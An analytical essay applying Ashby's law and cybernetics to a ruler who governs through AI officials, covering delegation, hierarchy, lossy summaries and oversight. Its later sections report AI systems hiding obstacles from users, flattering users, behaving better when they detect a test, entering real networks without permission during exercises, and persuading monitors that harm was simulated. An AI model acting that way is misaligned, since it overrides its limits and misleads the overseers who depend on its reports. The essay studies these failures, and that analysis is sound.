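Ashby and Bar-Yam seem to contradict each other because they are describing different systems. In Ashby's building, the temperature of one room doesn't affect any other, so 2,000 air-conditioners can work separately. If all the rooms instead shared one boiler that could heat only half of them on a cold night, each machine could still detect that its own room was cold, but it would have no way to determine which rooms should go without heat.

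Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam formalised a multi-scale version of Ashby's law that covers both cases. They begin with two rooms, each with its own thermostat. The thermostats must be able to act independently if the rooms' heating needs are independent, and must act together if those needs rise and fall together. In general, each part of a regulator has to match the part of the environment it deals with, which implies that the regulator must have at least as much complexity as its environment at *every scale*. An army of ants may behave in more fine detail than its surroundings require and still be unable to move a large object unless the ants coordinate.

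Take the imaginary country of 1,000 towns, with one of eight responses (3 bits) for each town. Let the scale be the number of towns that act together, and let the complexity at a scale be the number of bits in all the choices that move at least that many towns at once. Three ways of governing the country then look like this:

| Who chooses | Choices that move at least 1 town | At least 100 towns | All 1,000 towns |
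|---|---|---|---|
| Each town separately | 3,000 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Ten regions of 100 towns | 30 bits | 30 bits | 0 |
| The capital, for all towns alike | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |

The complexity in each row adds up to 3,000 bits across scales 1 to 1,000, whether it is 3,000 bits at one scale, 30 at each of a hundred, or 3 at each of a thousand. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam call this the sum rule, and it gives exact figures for the trade-off between coordination and local variation.

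A ruler who makes every choice personally and sends out one order is in the bottom row of the table. Giving each town an AI official with standing instructions moves the country up the table. The 3,000 bits of local choice then never pass through the ruler, so his capacity doesn't limit them. Ashby is right about these decisions, and Bar-Yam's argument doesn't apply to them because it concerns only behavior in which the parts affect each other.

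*An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* (2019) uses health care to illustrate the difference. Delivering a vaccine is a large but simple task, and a top-down organisation does it well because nearly everyone gets the same thing. Managing individual patients' cases requires a lot of local variation. Similarly, in war, a large and tightly controlled army has the advantage in open country, but a guerrilla force can do better in jungle or mountains, as the American army found in Vietnam and the Soviet army in Afghanistan. A ruler fighting in the mountains used to have to trust local officers to make their own decisions. AI-directed units could in principle make many different local decisions without those officers, which is one reason to take the argument about coups seriously.

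Coordinated choices are harder to delegate. Suppose all 1,000 towns run short of grain in the same week, and the national reserve can feed only 300 of them. Each town's AI official can judge how bad the town's shortage is. But if every official approves the local request, they will promise more than three times the grain in the reserve.

Somebody has to choose the 300 towns. Stating the choice takes about 876 bits, which the ruler can convey in a minute and a half at 10 bits a second. Making a good choice is much harder, because every town has to be compared with the others. The same introduction illustrates this with a system and an environment that each have ten possible behaviors. The system has enough variety to match its environment, but there are 3,628,800 ways to pair the two lists, and somebody has to find the right one. The introduction therefore concludes that a hierarchy fails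 when its largest decisions are too complex for any individual or committee to get right, and its main example is the failure of command economies. This differs a little from Bar-Yam's earlier conclusion about hierarchies.

One way a country can make these decisions without relying on one person's mind is to let its parts deal with each other directly. Towns with spare grain can sell it to towns without, and cities can copy policies that have worked elsewhere, so the whole country does something more complex than anyone planned. Bar-Yam thought modern societies had to work like this. AI officials could do the same, for example by bargaining with one another over the reserve. The ruler would not control the result in Bar-Yam's sense, because no one at the top would be making the choice.

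The other way is to put an AI system at the top and let it compare the 1,000 towns and draw up the list. The AI's capacity, instead of the ruler's, then limits the country's coordinated behavior. Bar-Yam's reasoning still holds, since it doesn't depend on the controller being human. But the AI may not be good enough. It is still harder to show that an AI can allocate a whole city's food well, day after day, than to show that it can produce a proof.

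The ruler would still decide what the grain is for. If he wants as few deaths as possible, the AI will pick one set of towns, and if he wants the garrison towns quiet, it will pick another. He can state either goal in a sentence, and he is back in the position of Ashby's controller, who names the outcome and leaves the disturbances to a regulator. He loses some of the benefit if he insists on approving the list town by town. To improve the list, he would need to know things about the towns that the AI has missed, and he has time to learn about only a few towns.

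### How many levels a ruler needs

AI could also change the number of levels between the ruler and the public. The Finnish social philosopher Arvid Aulin proposed a *law of requisite hierarchy*, under which the weaker and more uncertain the available regulators are, the more hierarchy it takes to get the same result (quoted in Joslyn 1993, *Law of Requisite Hierarchy*). *The Law of Requisite Hierarchy* (Aulin-Ahmavaara 1979) bases the law on an extension of Ashby's theory to amplifying regulation.

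Principia Cybernetica Web's *Control hierarchy* explains that a regulator usually removes only part of the variety it faces. A second regulator above it can deal with some of what is left, and a third with some of what is left after that. Suppose again that a million problems arise in a country every day and that the ruler can deal with 100. If each level settles 90 per cent of the problems it receives, it takes four levels to reduce the million to 100. If each level settles 99 per cent, it takes two. If AI officials could settle 99.99 per cent, the ruler would need only one level of them.

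Each extra level can add noise, distortion and delay, because information has to go up through it and orders have to come down. If each level passes on 95 per cent of what matters, about 90 per cent survives two levels and 81 per cent survives four. Principia Cybernetica Web therefore recommends making each level as capable as possible before adding another. It attributes the trend towards flatter organisations to better education, management and technology.

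Aulin mentions the regulators' uncertainty as well as their ability, and greater ability may not bring less uncertainty. An AI official that settles nearly every claim correctly but occasionally does something unexpected may need another level above it to catch the exceptions. Some of the levels that its ability made unnecessary would then be needed again for supervision.

Aulin thought the law was good for democracy. He expected societies to need less hierarchy as their production per person rose, so that people would steer themselves more and be steered less by others (van der Zouwen, 1983, *Self-Steering and Social Hierarchy; the Sociocybernetics of Arvid Aulin*). This assumes that the more capable regulators are people. If they are machines that answer to one ruler, a country could lose most of its levels of officials without its citizens gaining any control over their own affairs.

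## What AI passes up to the ruler and what it leaves out

A ruler who leaves a million cases a day to AI officials still has to decide what they should aim for and notice when the country has changed enough that their aims should change too. He can't read the million files, so he depends on a short report of them, which an AI system will probably write. In Beer's terms, that system is an attenuator, and the ruler can respond only to what it lets through.

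### What a summary can't give back

Suppose again that a province can suffer 64 kinds of crisis (6 bits), and that an AI system reports each one to the ruler under one of eight headings. Even if the ruler has 64 different responses ready, he can't distinguish between crises that reach him under the same heading, so he can match at most eight different responses to what is happening. Cleverer advisers can't help by studying the report, because they see the same heading.

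Information theorists call this limit the *data-processing inequality*. Write X for the crisis, S for the summary and R for the response. If the response depends on the crisis only through the summary, then

I(X;R) ≤ I(X;S) ≤ log₂ 8 = 3 bits

where I is mutual information, as in Ashby's law. If no response gives the same result for two kinds of crisis, the ruler is left with at least eight different outcomes, and his other 56 responses are useless to him.

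The limit applies to each report separately, but other reports and other sources can add information. Ten daily reports with eight possible values each can carry up to 30 bits together, so a ruler who reads them in order might tell a drought from a flood by how the shortage develops. He might also know from a map that the province has only one bridge.

A language model can expand a short report into a long one, which makes it easy to forget that the details left out of the original are still missing. If a province reports only "food shortage", a model can write a convincing page about shuttered mills and queues outside bakeries. Those details come from descriptions of other food shortages in its training data. They may well be true of this one, if food shortages are much alike, but the page contains no more information about the province than the two words did.

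### When the loss does no harm

Ashby's butler, who had to serve one of three guests from a cellar of whisky, gin and sherry, can also illustrate what makes a summary good enough. Suppose a footman sees the guest first and tells the butler only whether it is a man or a woman. If the guest is a man, the butler doesn't learn which of the two he is, but he can serve sherry, which suits both. Now suppose the footman reports only whether the guest came by car, and that Mr A and Mrs B drive while Mr C walks. This report also has two possible values, but no drink in the cellar suits both drivers, so the butler will sometimes serve the wrong one.

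A summary is therefore harmless if, for every heading, the ruler has a response that is acceptable in all the cases under it. Both of the footman's reports contain at most one bit, so we can't tell which is harmless by counting bits.

The same summary can also go from harmless to harmful when the available responses change. If the cellar holds white wine and brandy instead, the butler has to give Mr A the wine and Mr C the brandy, so the summary "a man" is no longer enough. Similarly, an AI system might report both strikes and broken machines as "factory stopped". That does no harm as long as the ruler's only response is to buy the missing goods abroad. Once he has a repair team to send, he needs to know which factories have broken machines.

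Whoever writes the summary has to know what the ruler wants and what he can do, and keep up when either changes. With Beer's filter, specialists set an acceptable range for each figure in advance, and anyone could look it up. A language model instructed to "tell me anything important" decides case by case what is important. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a new model that fills routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. That is good behavior in an assistant, but in a government it means that the model decides which gaps are routine, and the ruler never hears about those.

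The ruler could check for omissions by reading some of the files himself. Suppose the AI leaves something important out of its report on one file in 100. If he reads 300 files at random, he has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one omission, and at ten minutes a file this takes 50 hours. If the AI makes a serious omission in only one file in 10,000, he would have to read about 30,000 files for the same chance, which would take 5,000 hours. Spot checks can therefore show him whether routine reports, such as those on pensions, are careless, but they are nearly useless for finding a single serious omission, such as a colonel's request for the keys to the armoury.

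The ruler could have a second AI system check the first. If each system misses 5 per cent of the important facts, and their mistakes are independent, together they will miss only 0.25 per cent. But if the second system is a copy of the first, or learned from much the same data, it may miss nearly the same 5 per cent.

### Frightened officials

Rulers received unreliable reports long before AI. An official whose career depends on the harvest has a reason to overstate it, and so does the superior who passes the figure on. If officials at four levels each add 5 per cent, a harvest of 100 tonnes reaches the ruler as nearly 122.

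A ruler can correct for this kind of exaggeration if he knows how much officials add. If everyone always adds 5 per cent at each of four levels, he can divide the final number by about 1.22 to get the true figure. He loses more information when officials exaggerate by different amounts, depending on how scared they are. If they all report that they have met the quota whatever the state of the fields, the report has only one possible value and carries no information.

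Punishing people for bad news makes this more likely. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* gives the extreme example of the Soviet Union's 1937 census. The findings displeased the government, and it executed the civil servants in charge, which gave whoever ran the next census a very good reason to report the population the government expected.

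Censorship makes it harder for a ruler to learn what the public thinks. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, writes that authoritarian rulers censor to stop discontented people from finding one another. They also want to know how discontented people are, because a small protest can bring down a government that has misjudged the public mood, as happened in Tunisia. But people who are afraid to speak to each other are also afraid to speak where the government can hear. Farrell thinks this is why such governments quietly run opinion polls that only officials may read and set up systems for petitions.

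### Measuring growth from space

*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) gives the best measurement of how far official figures depart from the truth. It compares the growth governments reported with the light satellites recorded at night. Lights get brighter as an economy grows, and a statistics office can't easily change a satellite image.

He used data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, with GDP figures from the World Bank and ratings of political freedom from Freedom House. For each type of government, he estimated how much reported GDP rises as the lights get brighter. Suppose 10 per cent more light goes with 3 per cent more reported GDP in democracies and 4 per cent more in autocracies. Then either autocracies really do produce more for the same increase in light, or their governments are exaggerating GDP.

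Martinez estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth rate by about 35 per cent, so true growth of 2 per cent becomes 2.7 per cent in the official figures. After 20 years of such reports, the official economy would be about 15 per cent larger than the real one.

The gap remained after Martinez checked many possible innocent explanations, such as the mix of industries or the level of development. It was also wider where governments had more reason to exaggerate or fewer constraints on doing so. An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017), lists some of these occasions: years of low growth, the run-up to elections and the period after a country stops qualifying for foreign aid. This is the most persuasive part of the evidence, because it's hard to see why the true relation between night-time light and output would change around elections.

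Democracies exaggerate growth too, which makes them a less secure baseline. Ho Fai Chan and colleagues used night lights to study democracies and found that overstating growth by about 1 per cent came before a rise of about 0.5 per cent in voters' support for the government. Martinez measured how much more autocracies exaggerate than democracies do, so the full exaggeration in autocracies could be larger than 35 per cent.

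His figures also can't show whether a governor has fooled the ruler or the ruler knows the true figure and wants to fool foreign lenders. The link with foreign aid suggests that at least some of the exaggeration is meant for outsiders. The Chinese premier Li Keqiang allegedly admitted that his country's GDP estimates were unreliable, so people at the top may sometimes know that a number is wrong without knowing the right one.

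Martinez's method matters as much to a ruler with AI as the result. It needed no cooperation from provincial officials, and a ruler could use satellites in the same way to check governors' reports on harvests, building sites or traffic. AI systems could look at every field in the country each morning, which no staff of human analysts could do. But the check might stop working once officials knew about it, because a governor whose promotion depended on how bright his province looked could leave the street lamps on.

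### Whether AI shows the ruler the country

The historian Yuval Harari has argued since 2018 that AI suits dictators. In his view, 20th-century regimes that gathered all their information in one place were at a disadvantage because nobody there could make use of so much. AI can use it, so concentrating information might become a "decisive advantage". Governments would use AI to monitor what people say and do, work out what they want, and manipulate them.

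Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) took the opposite view in *Spirals of Delusion*. Their thesis, which MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized* quotes, is that AI can undermine autocracies by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" at the expense of an accurate picture of the world. They contrasted this with the common view that China's billion-plus citizens and weak protections against surveillance give it an advantage in AI, for which they cited the computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee, who has called data the new oil and China the new OPEC.

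They had two main reasons. Officials falsify politically important data before any machine sees it, and a machine that learns from false figures will produce false conclusions. AI can also feed a ruler's mistakes back to him as if they were new evidence.

Suppose two towns are equally discontented, but by chance the police record 60 offences in one and 40 in the other. An AI system then sends 60 per cent of the patrols to the first town. Patrols record the offences they see, so next month's figures are about 60 and 40 again, which seems to confirm that the first town is worse. If the system instead sends the first town more than 60 per cent of the patrols, the gap will grow. Any country's police can make this mistake, but Farrell and his co-authors expected it to last longer in an autocracy, where few people are free to point it out.

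As Farrell himself later wrote, these were "plausibility claims", with an argument behind them but no test. (He was at least as hard on Harari's.)

### Eddie Yang's test

Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, independently reached a similar argument and tested it in a study of the software that censors use to find politically sensitive posts. He scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, with a sensitivity model that a Chinese social media company had used. He could then train models on posts like these and measure how well they learned to recognize sensitive ones.

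Censorship models learned poorly because people who expect censorship don't write what they think. A model trained only on cautious posts is poor at predicting what the same people might write in a crisis, when the censors need it most. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), Yang called this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". The more a government represses people, the less information its training data contains, and the worse its AI performs.

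Giving the models more of the same data barely helped, as you would expect if the problem is bias rather than a shortage of examples. If every unhappy person tells a pollster that he is happy, asking 10 million people gives the same wrong answer as asking 1,000. The models became significantly more accurate when they were also given Twitter posts in which Chinese speakers discussed the same subjects openly, because the Chinese government could not delete them.

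The results also give some support to Harari's side, since a censor can partly solve the problem by importing data. But the censor then depends on people in freer countries continuing to speak their minds. One reader of Farrell's post recalled an old joke that after the worldwide victory of communism, the Soviets would keep Finland capitalist to know what things cost. Martinez's method also depends on freer countries, because he needed figures from democracies to work out how much GDP a given amount of light represents.

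*The Authoritarian Data Problem*, a later paper by Yang and Molly Roberts, argues that text from democracies improves the AI that autocracies use for repression, and that censored text from autocracies ends up in the training data of AI that companies in democracies build. A ruler who buys a foreign model to get an outside view may therefore get back some of his own propaganda.

Yang's experiment provides only limited evidence about a ruler. It measured how well software identifies sensitive posts, which is a narrower task than understanding what a country's people want, and it did not measure whether the mistakes put any government in danger. It also dealt with public writing, whereas a government can read private messages too and keep a copy of whatever it deletes. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a man in China who sent a colleague a joke on the messaging app WeChat about Xi Jinping's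 reference to immortality. The message vanished from the sender's phone, and the colleague never got it. If the joke was stored, the government lost no information by deleting it, but it does lose information once the two men have learned not to joke on WeChat.

Another reader, LFC, made a more basic objection to Farrell. The Chinese Communist Party has governed since 1949 using reports from local officials and neighbourhood informants, and it survived without especially good data on public opinion. LFC attributed its survival to a cohesive elite and close ties between the party and the army. The objection is strong if the ruler only wants to stay in office, because he then needs to distinguish very few states of public opinion, but it is much weaker if he wants to run schools that parents like.

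Harari's view seems closer to the truth for things that people can't easily disguise or have no reason to, such as how many lorries crossed a bridge. Farrell and Yang are more convincing about what people think, and about any figure that somebody's career depends on. A ruler needs both kinds of information, but AI has improved the supply of the first much more.

### How faithfully AI systems report

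An AI system can distort what it passes up to the ruler even though, unlike a governor, it has no career or family to protect.

AI summaries often distort a limited finding by making it sound general. Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original scientific texts. A summary overgeneralised if, for instance, it turned "the drug helped these patients" into "the drug helps patients". Three of the models overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, and most of the ten did so to some extent even when told to be accurate. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in those by human experts.

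The models in that study are now well over a year old, and scientific papers differ from provincial reports, but the same error would matter to a ruler. If inspectors found dry wells in three of the 40 villages they visited, and the summary reads "village wells are running dry", he may send water to the whole region. Readers are unlikely to check the statement because it is so close to the truth.

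*Sycophancy* is the tendency of AI models to tell people what they want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, people who had talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make up after a quarrel, yet they rated its answers as better and trusted it more. Developers who train models on users' ratings may therefore be training them to flatter.

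A ruler can guess which way a frightened governor will distort his report, but a sycophantic model slants its answers toward what the ruler himself seems to believe. If he asks whether his excellent new grain policy is working, and the model says yes regardless of the harvest, the answer only reflects his own opinion and he learns nothing about the grain. A user who is wrong about a quarrel can ask a friend for an honest opinion, but a ruler whose friends are afraid of him may have been relying on the AI for one.

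Using a single model everywhere also makes distortions harder to notice. Suppose each of 300 governors has a 90 per cent chance of concealing a national shortage. If they decide independently, about 30 of them will report it. If one AI system writes all 300 reports and has the same 90 per cent chance of leaving the shortage out, there is a 90 per cent chance that the ruler won't hear about it from any province. Real governors don't decide independently, since they fear the same ruler, but their reports would still vary more than those of a single model.

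More recent evidence concerns AI systems that report on their own work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

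Suppose a ruler asks for the total in all the state granaries, but the file for one province is missing. If the AI adds up the rest and doesn't mention the gap, the ruler can't tell that the total is incomplete, even though a partial total and a complete one call for different actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety tests, calls this problem "Blocker Deception". Whether the model meant to deceive anyone makes little difference to the ruler, because the total leaves out the province either way.

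OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions, but did not eliminate them, by adding instructions to Codex, its tool for programming with AI. A ruler's staff could add instructions too. But OpenAI could write its instructions because it had built tests in which it knew about every obstacle beforehand and could compare the model's report with the truth. A ruler's staff would have to build similar tests for granaries, prisons and barracks.

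Such tests may also become less reliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, repeats OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested than its predecessor did. He expects tests to become more misleading, so similar scores would mean that the models' actual behavior was getting worse. If he is right, a ruler who plants false files to see whether the AI mentions them may get better reporting during the test than on an ordinary day.

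Reporting can improve from one model to the next. On one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra made false claims about its own abilities about a third as often as the company's previous leading model. Reporting can also get worse, as it did with the omitted obstacles, so a ruler who replaces his AI system every few months would have to check the new system's reporting each time.

### Asking the AI

If an AI system writes a ruler's report, he can ask the system for more than the report contains, which he can't do with a printed report alone. This is the best reply to the worry that summaries leave things out.

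OpenAI made a similar change for its own models. A language model can work with only so much text at once, so on long jobs earlier models replaced the record of their work with a summary, sometimes many times. Each summary could lose details, such as why an attempted fix had failed. GPT-6 Astra can keep notes instead. The data-processing inequality still applies, so details missing from the notes can't be recovered from the notes alone, but the model can search the earlier text for them.

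Questions also save a ruler time. If each answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities, ten yes-or-no questions are enough to find one restless town among 1,000, and twenty are enough to find one case in a million. To find the same answer in a complete list, he would have to read most of it. He can also make flattery harder by not revealing the answer he hopes for, putting the same question to two different systems, or asking for the best argument against his own policy.

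But each question is about something the ruler already has in mind. He can quickly locate a mutiny he suspects, but if it has never occurred to him that customs officers might be helping the opposition, he won't ask about them, and the evidence can sit in the archive for years. He can ask "What should I be worried about?", but then the AI decides what to include, just as it did when it wrote the summary.

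A standing instruction based on the ruler's goals works better. If he asks to hear about anything that could raise the price of bread, he doesn't have to foresee mill fires or a second port. The AI still has to recognize the threat, and it will do this best for dangers people have often written about. It has a fair chance of warning him about a plot that resembles earlier ones, but a much smaller chance if the plot uses a new method or looks like ordinary business until the last day.

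Time also limits the ruler. A 200-word answer takes about a minute to read, so if he did nothing else for twelve hours a day, he could read 720 answers a day. At that rate, asking about ten subjects in each of 1,000 towns would take him about two weeks, and the answers about the first towns would be that old by the time he finished.

Like Beer's filter, an AI that answers questions can't report what nobody recorded. If soldiers complain about their pay only after leaving their phones in another room, the AI will have no record of it, but a sergeant who was there might be willing to tell the ruler.

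## AI systems as a further source of variety to be controlled

Any AI system capable enough to run part of a state has many possible behaviors, and the ruler wants only some of them. For example, an AI official that can send grain to a hungry town can also send it to the wrong town. The unwanted behaviors are disturbances in Ashby's sense. According to the second half of premise 4, supervising such officials brings back the shortage of capacity that led the ruler to use them.

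### What the ruler has to rule out

Suppose again that AI officials settle a million cases a day. If the ruler had to work out the right decision in every case in order to check it, he would have gained nothing by delegating. But he doesn't need to know which acceptable decision an official made. He only needs to know about the unacceptable ones, and if these are rare, it takes very little information to say where they are:

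| Share of cases that go wrong | Wrong decisions a day | Bits to say which cases | Time to take this in at 10 bits a second | Time to spend ten minutes on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 469,000 | 13 hours | 16,667 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 80,800 | 2¼ hours | 1,667 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 11,400 | 19 minutes | 167 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1,470 | 2½ minutes | 17 hours |
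| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 181 | 18 seconds | 1⅔ hours |

The requirement is strictest in the last column. In a twelve-hour day the ruler can spend ten minutes on each of 72 wrong decisions, so he needs help if his officials get more than about one case in 14,000 wrong. Even at that error rate, someone or something else has to find the 72 wrong decisions for him.

Ashby would have called reliable good behavior a constraint. An AI official that could betray the ruler but never does is like the traffic light that uses only four of its eight patterns. AI researchers aim for *alignment*, which here means that the system does what the ruler wants. Alignment reduces a system's effective variety (what it will do) without reducing its intrinsic variety (what it can do). The ruler can therefore have far less variety than his officials, provided that the constraint holds. Whether it holds depends on the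 particular AI system and can't be determined from Ashby's law.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes a trade-off between variety and alignment, because rules that keep a subordinate obedient usually also limit how it can respond to problems. If the ruler forbids AI officials to move soldiers without his approval, they can't use the army against him, but they also can't send soldiers to fill sandbags when a river floods while he is asleep. The paper cites the philosopher Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which a person keeps control of the result by giving up some control over the details.

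### A well-run country that the ruler did not choose

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. The goals have to be attainable, and they can't be things that would happen anyway. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example.

The paper lists four requirements. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and change them later. The loop of sensing, deciding and intervening must work, and it must have requisite variety. Any subordinates' goals must fit well enough with the goals they are supposed to serve.

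Suppose a ruler orders a canal. His AI officials calculate that a railway would carry more grain, so they build a railway, and transport improves. The officials have plenty of variety, and they sense, decide and intervene well. By Ashby's measure this is excellent regulation, because the measure doesn't depend on who chose the target set. But the ruler didn't get the canal he ordered, so he did not control what was built. Even if he had ordered a railway, he would not have been in control if the officials were going to build one whatever he said.

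The ruler also has to be able to change his mind. If he decides halfway through building the railway that he would rather have hospitals, and the officials finish the railway because those were their orders, they are no longer doing what he wants. Orders can also stop serving his goals when circumstances change. In the paper's running example, a delivery company gives a driver a route that suits both of them until bad weather closes the road. A driver who then sticks to the route is working against the company, although neither of them has changed their goals.

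However, subordinates don't need to share all of the ruler's goals, only those that bear on their work. The delivery company has no reason to care that a driver wants to learn the guitar, as long as he practises in his own time. Similarly, an AI official could have many odd tendencies that never affect its work. If the ruler knew which tendencies these were, he could safely ignore them.

The paper treats control as relative to a level and a person. The ruler might lose control of transport policy but remain secure in office, while the company that trained his officials gets the outcome it wanted.

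### How well the constraint holds

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four incidents in which its Claude models entered real organisations' computer systems without permission. The models were doing security exercises, and their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of work.

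The models kept trying to solve the exercise. Anthropic found no other goals, no coordination with other AI agents and no attempt to hide anything. It blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish the task. Human officials have both faults too. An AI official ordered to fill the granaries might convince itself that the villages are hiding food, and take their seed corn. A ruler therefore has to worry about officials that are trying hard to do what he asked, as well as about disloyal ones.

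Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what its models had done, and found no other cases as severe. Seven runs out of 481 million would be an excellent constraint by the standard of the table above. But Anthropic also built a simulated version of the worst incident, and the model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, was willing to take a severely harmful action in it about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did such things about 30 per cent of the time. (Anthropic is cautious about these rates, because the newer models said that they were in a simulation before doing any harm, and this time they were right.)

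The two results are compatible if very few of the 481 million transcripts put a model in that kind of situation. The table could mislead a ruler because it applies a single error rate to every case. Checking a million pension claims would give him the error rate for pension claims. The rate could be far higher in a week when the army is divided and his orders contradict each other, and he would have almost no earlier weeks like it to learn from.

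Developers can't train a model on every situation, so much depends on whether good behavior carries over to new ones. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on older Claude models with fictional dilemmas in which the AI could reach its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of the tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas only reduced this to 15 per cent. When the examples also gave good reasons for the behavior, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with more such examples it fell to about 1 per cent.

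They then trained the model on conversations much less like the test, in which a person has an ethical problem and the AI gives advice. This worked just as well with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did best on a broader assessment of its behavior. Training on dilemmas like those in the test had lowered the test score without improving the results of separate audits, which is dangerous because it hides the problem without removing much of it.

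This is encouraging for a ruler who can't foresee every case, since he could try to teach a model principles instead. But the principles in this experiment came from Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave. A model that has absorbed them might refuse to help jail a journalist, which for the ruler would be one more disturbance. None of these experiments tried to teach a model loyalty to one man. Such loyalty might carry over to new situations equally well, or it might conflict with so much of what the model has learned from human writing that it holds only in the situations the ruler's engineers anticipated.

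One small result suggests that safety training can be fragile. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and his colleagues think the model was partly dropping the character it had learned in safety training. If a ruler rents a well-behaved model and renames it the Minister of Supply, it may behave somewhat differently.

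Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic. His team at Anthropic studies what happens inside AI models, and he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", so attempts to shape Claude's character may change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The experiment with advice shows that some training carries over, but Lindsey's account suggests that much of it doesn't. Reliability can also fall from one model to the next. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. A ruler would need tests good enough to catch such problems, as OpenAI's did, and the patience to go without a new model that failed them.

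This constraint may become easier to meet. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems work on ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The systems proposed, tested and refined new training methods. The best methods significantly reduced each fault, and the gains carried over to a separate test and to larger models. Given up to eight hours, 28 experienced human researchers developed methods that did worse.

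All ten faults already had public tests that the AI systems could use to measure their progress. But before the four incidents, Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and couldn't be solved within its bounds. Without such a test, automated researchers would have had no score to improve. Running a state would also take systems more capable than those in most of these experiments, and good behavior in today's models may not last. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judged most language models of the time "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about later ones.

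### Why one inspection is not enough

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, uses Ashby's law to argue against relying on audits alone to control AI agents that choose their own steps. An audit acts once, while these agents keep producing new behavior, so it is the wrong kind of regulator for them. Janssen calls this an application of the law and doesn't claim to have proved it. By this reasoning, a ruler whose inspectors tested his AI officials thoroughly in January shouldn't rely on that test alone for the rest of the year.

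The argument doesn't cover every machine. In Ashby's table game, the winning rule consists of three replies, so an inspector who has checked all three doesn't need to check again. An AI official needs repeated inspection because it will meet cases the inspector never thought of, and because its developer may replace it with a new version.

Recent experience supports Janssen. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. A model may also recognise when it is being audited. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Anthropic's tests found Claude 4.5 Sonnet misaligned 0 per cent of the time, but the model could tell when it was being tested and behaved much better then.

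If the ruler wants oversight all year round, he needs records of what his officials do, but a list of their actions may not be enough. In Janssen's example, a company allows one AI agent to read confidential documents about a deal and another to send messages to its traders. There is a breach only if information from the documents reached the traders, and a list of actions doesn't show whether it did, even if nobody has tampered with the list. A ruler could have the same problem if one AI official reads the army's orders and another answers questions from journalists.

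Checking a million cases one at a time can miss the violations that matter most. Information can pass between any of the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 AI officials, or through three or four officials in turn. The record has to show where each piece of information came from and what kind it is. Janssen adds that such a record can be perfectly readable and still false.

### Setting AI to watch AI

The ruler has no time to read these records, so another AI system would have to do it. He would then have to trust that system, but this is a smaller problem than trusting the official it watches. The official can write letters, move money and give orders, while a monitor that can only allow or block an action has two possible outputs, so engineers can test a much larger share of what it might do.

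Anthropic tested several monitors on its incidents. New monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught the behavior. Others, which read a model's written reasoning afterwards for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have missed the worst incident because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. An AI official that has convinced itself of something may therefore also convince its supervisor.

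In the same assessment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely than the original to conclude that the system was real. A supervisor may therefore do better if it sees what an official saw but not the official's arguments.

Reading a model's reasoning is also becoming less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. His team is working on monitors that inspect the activity inside a model. A ruler would need access to the model's internals to use such monitors, and companies that sell the use of a model over the internet don't normally provide that access.

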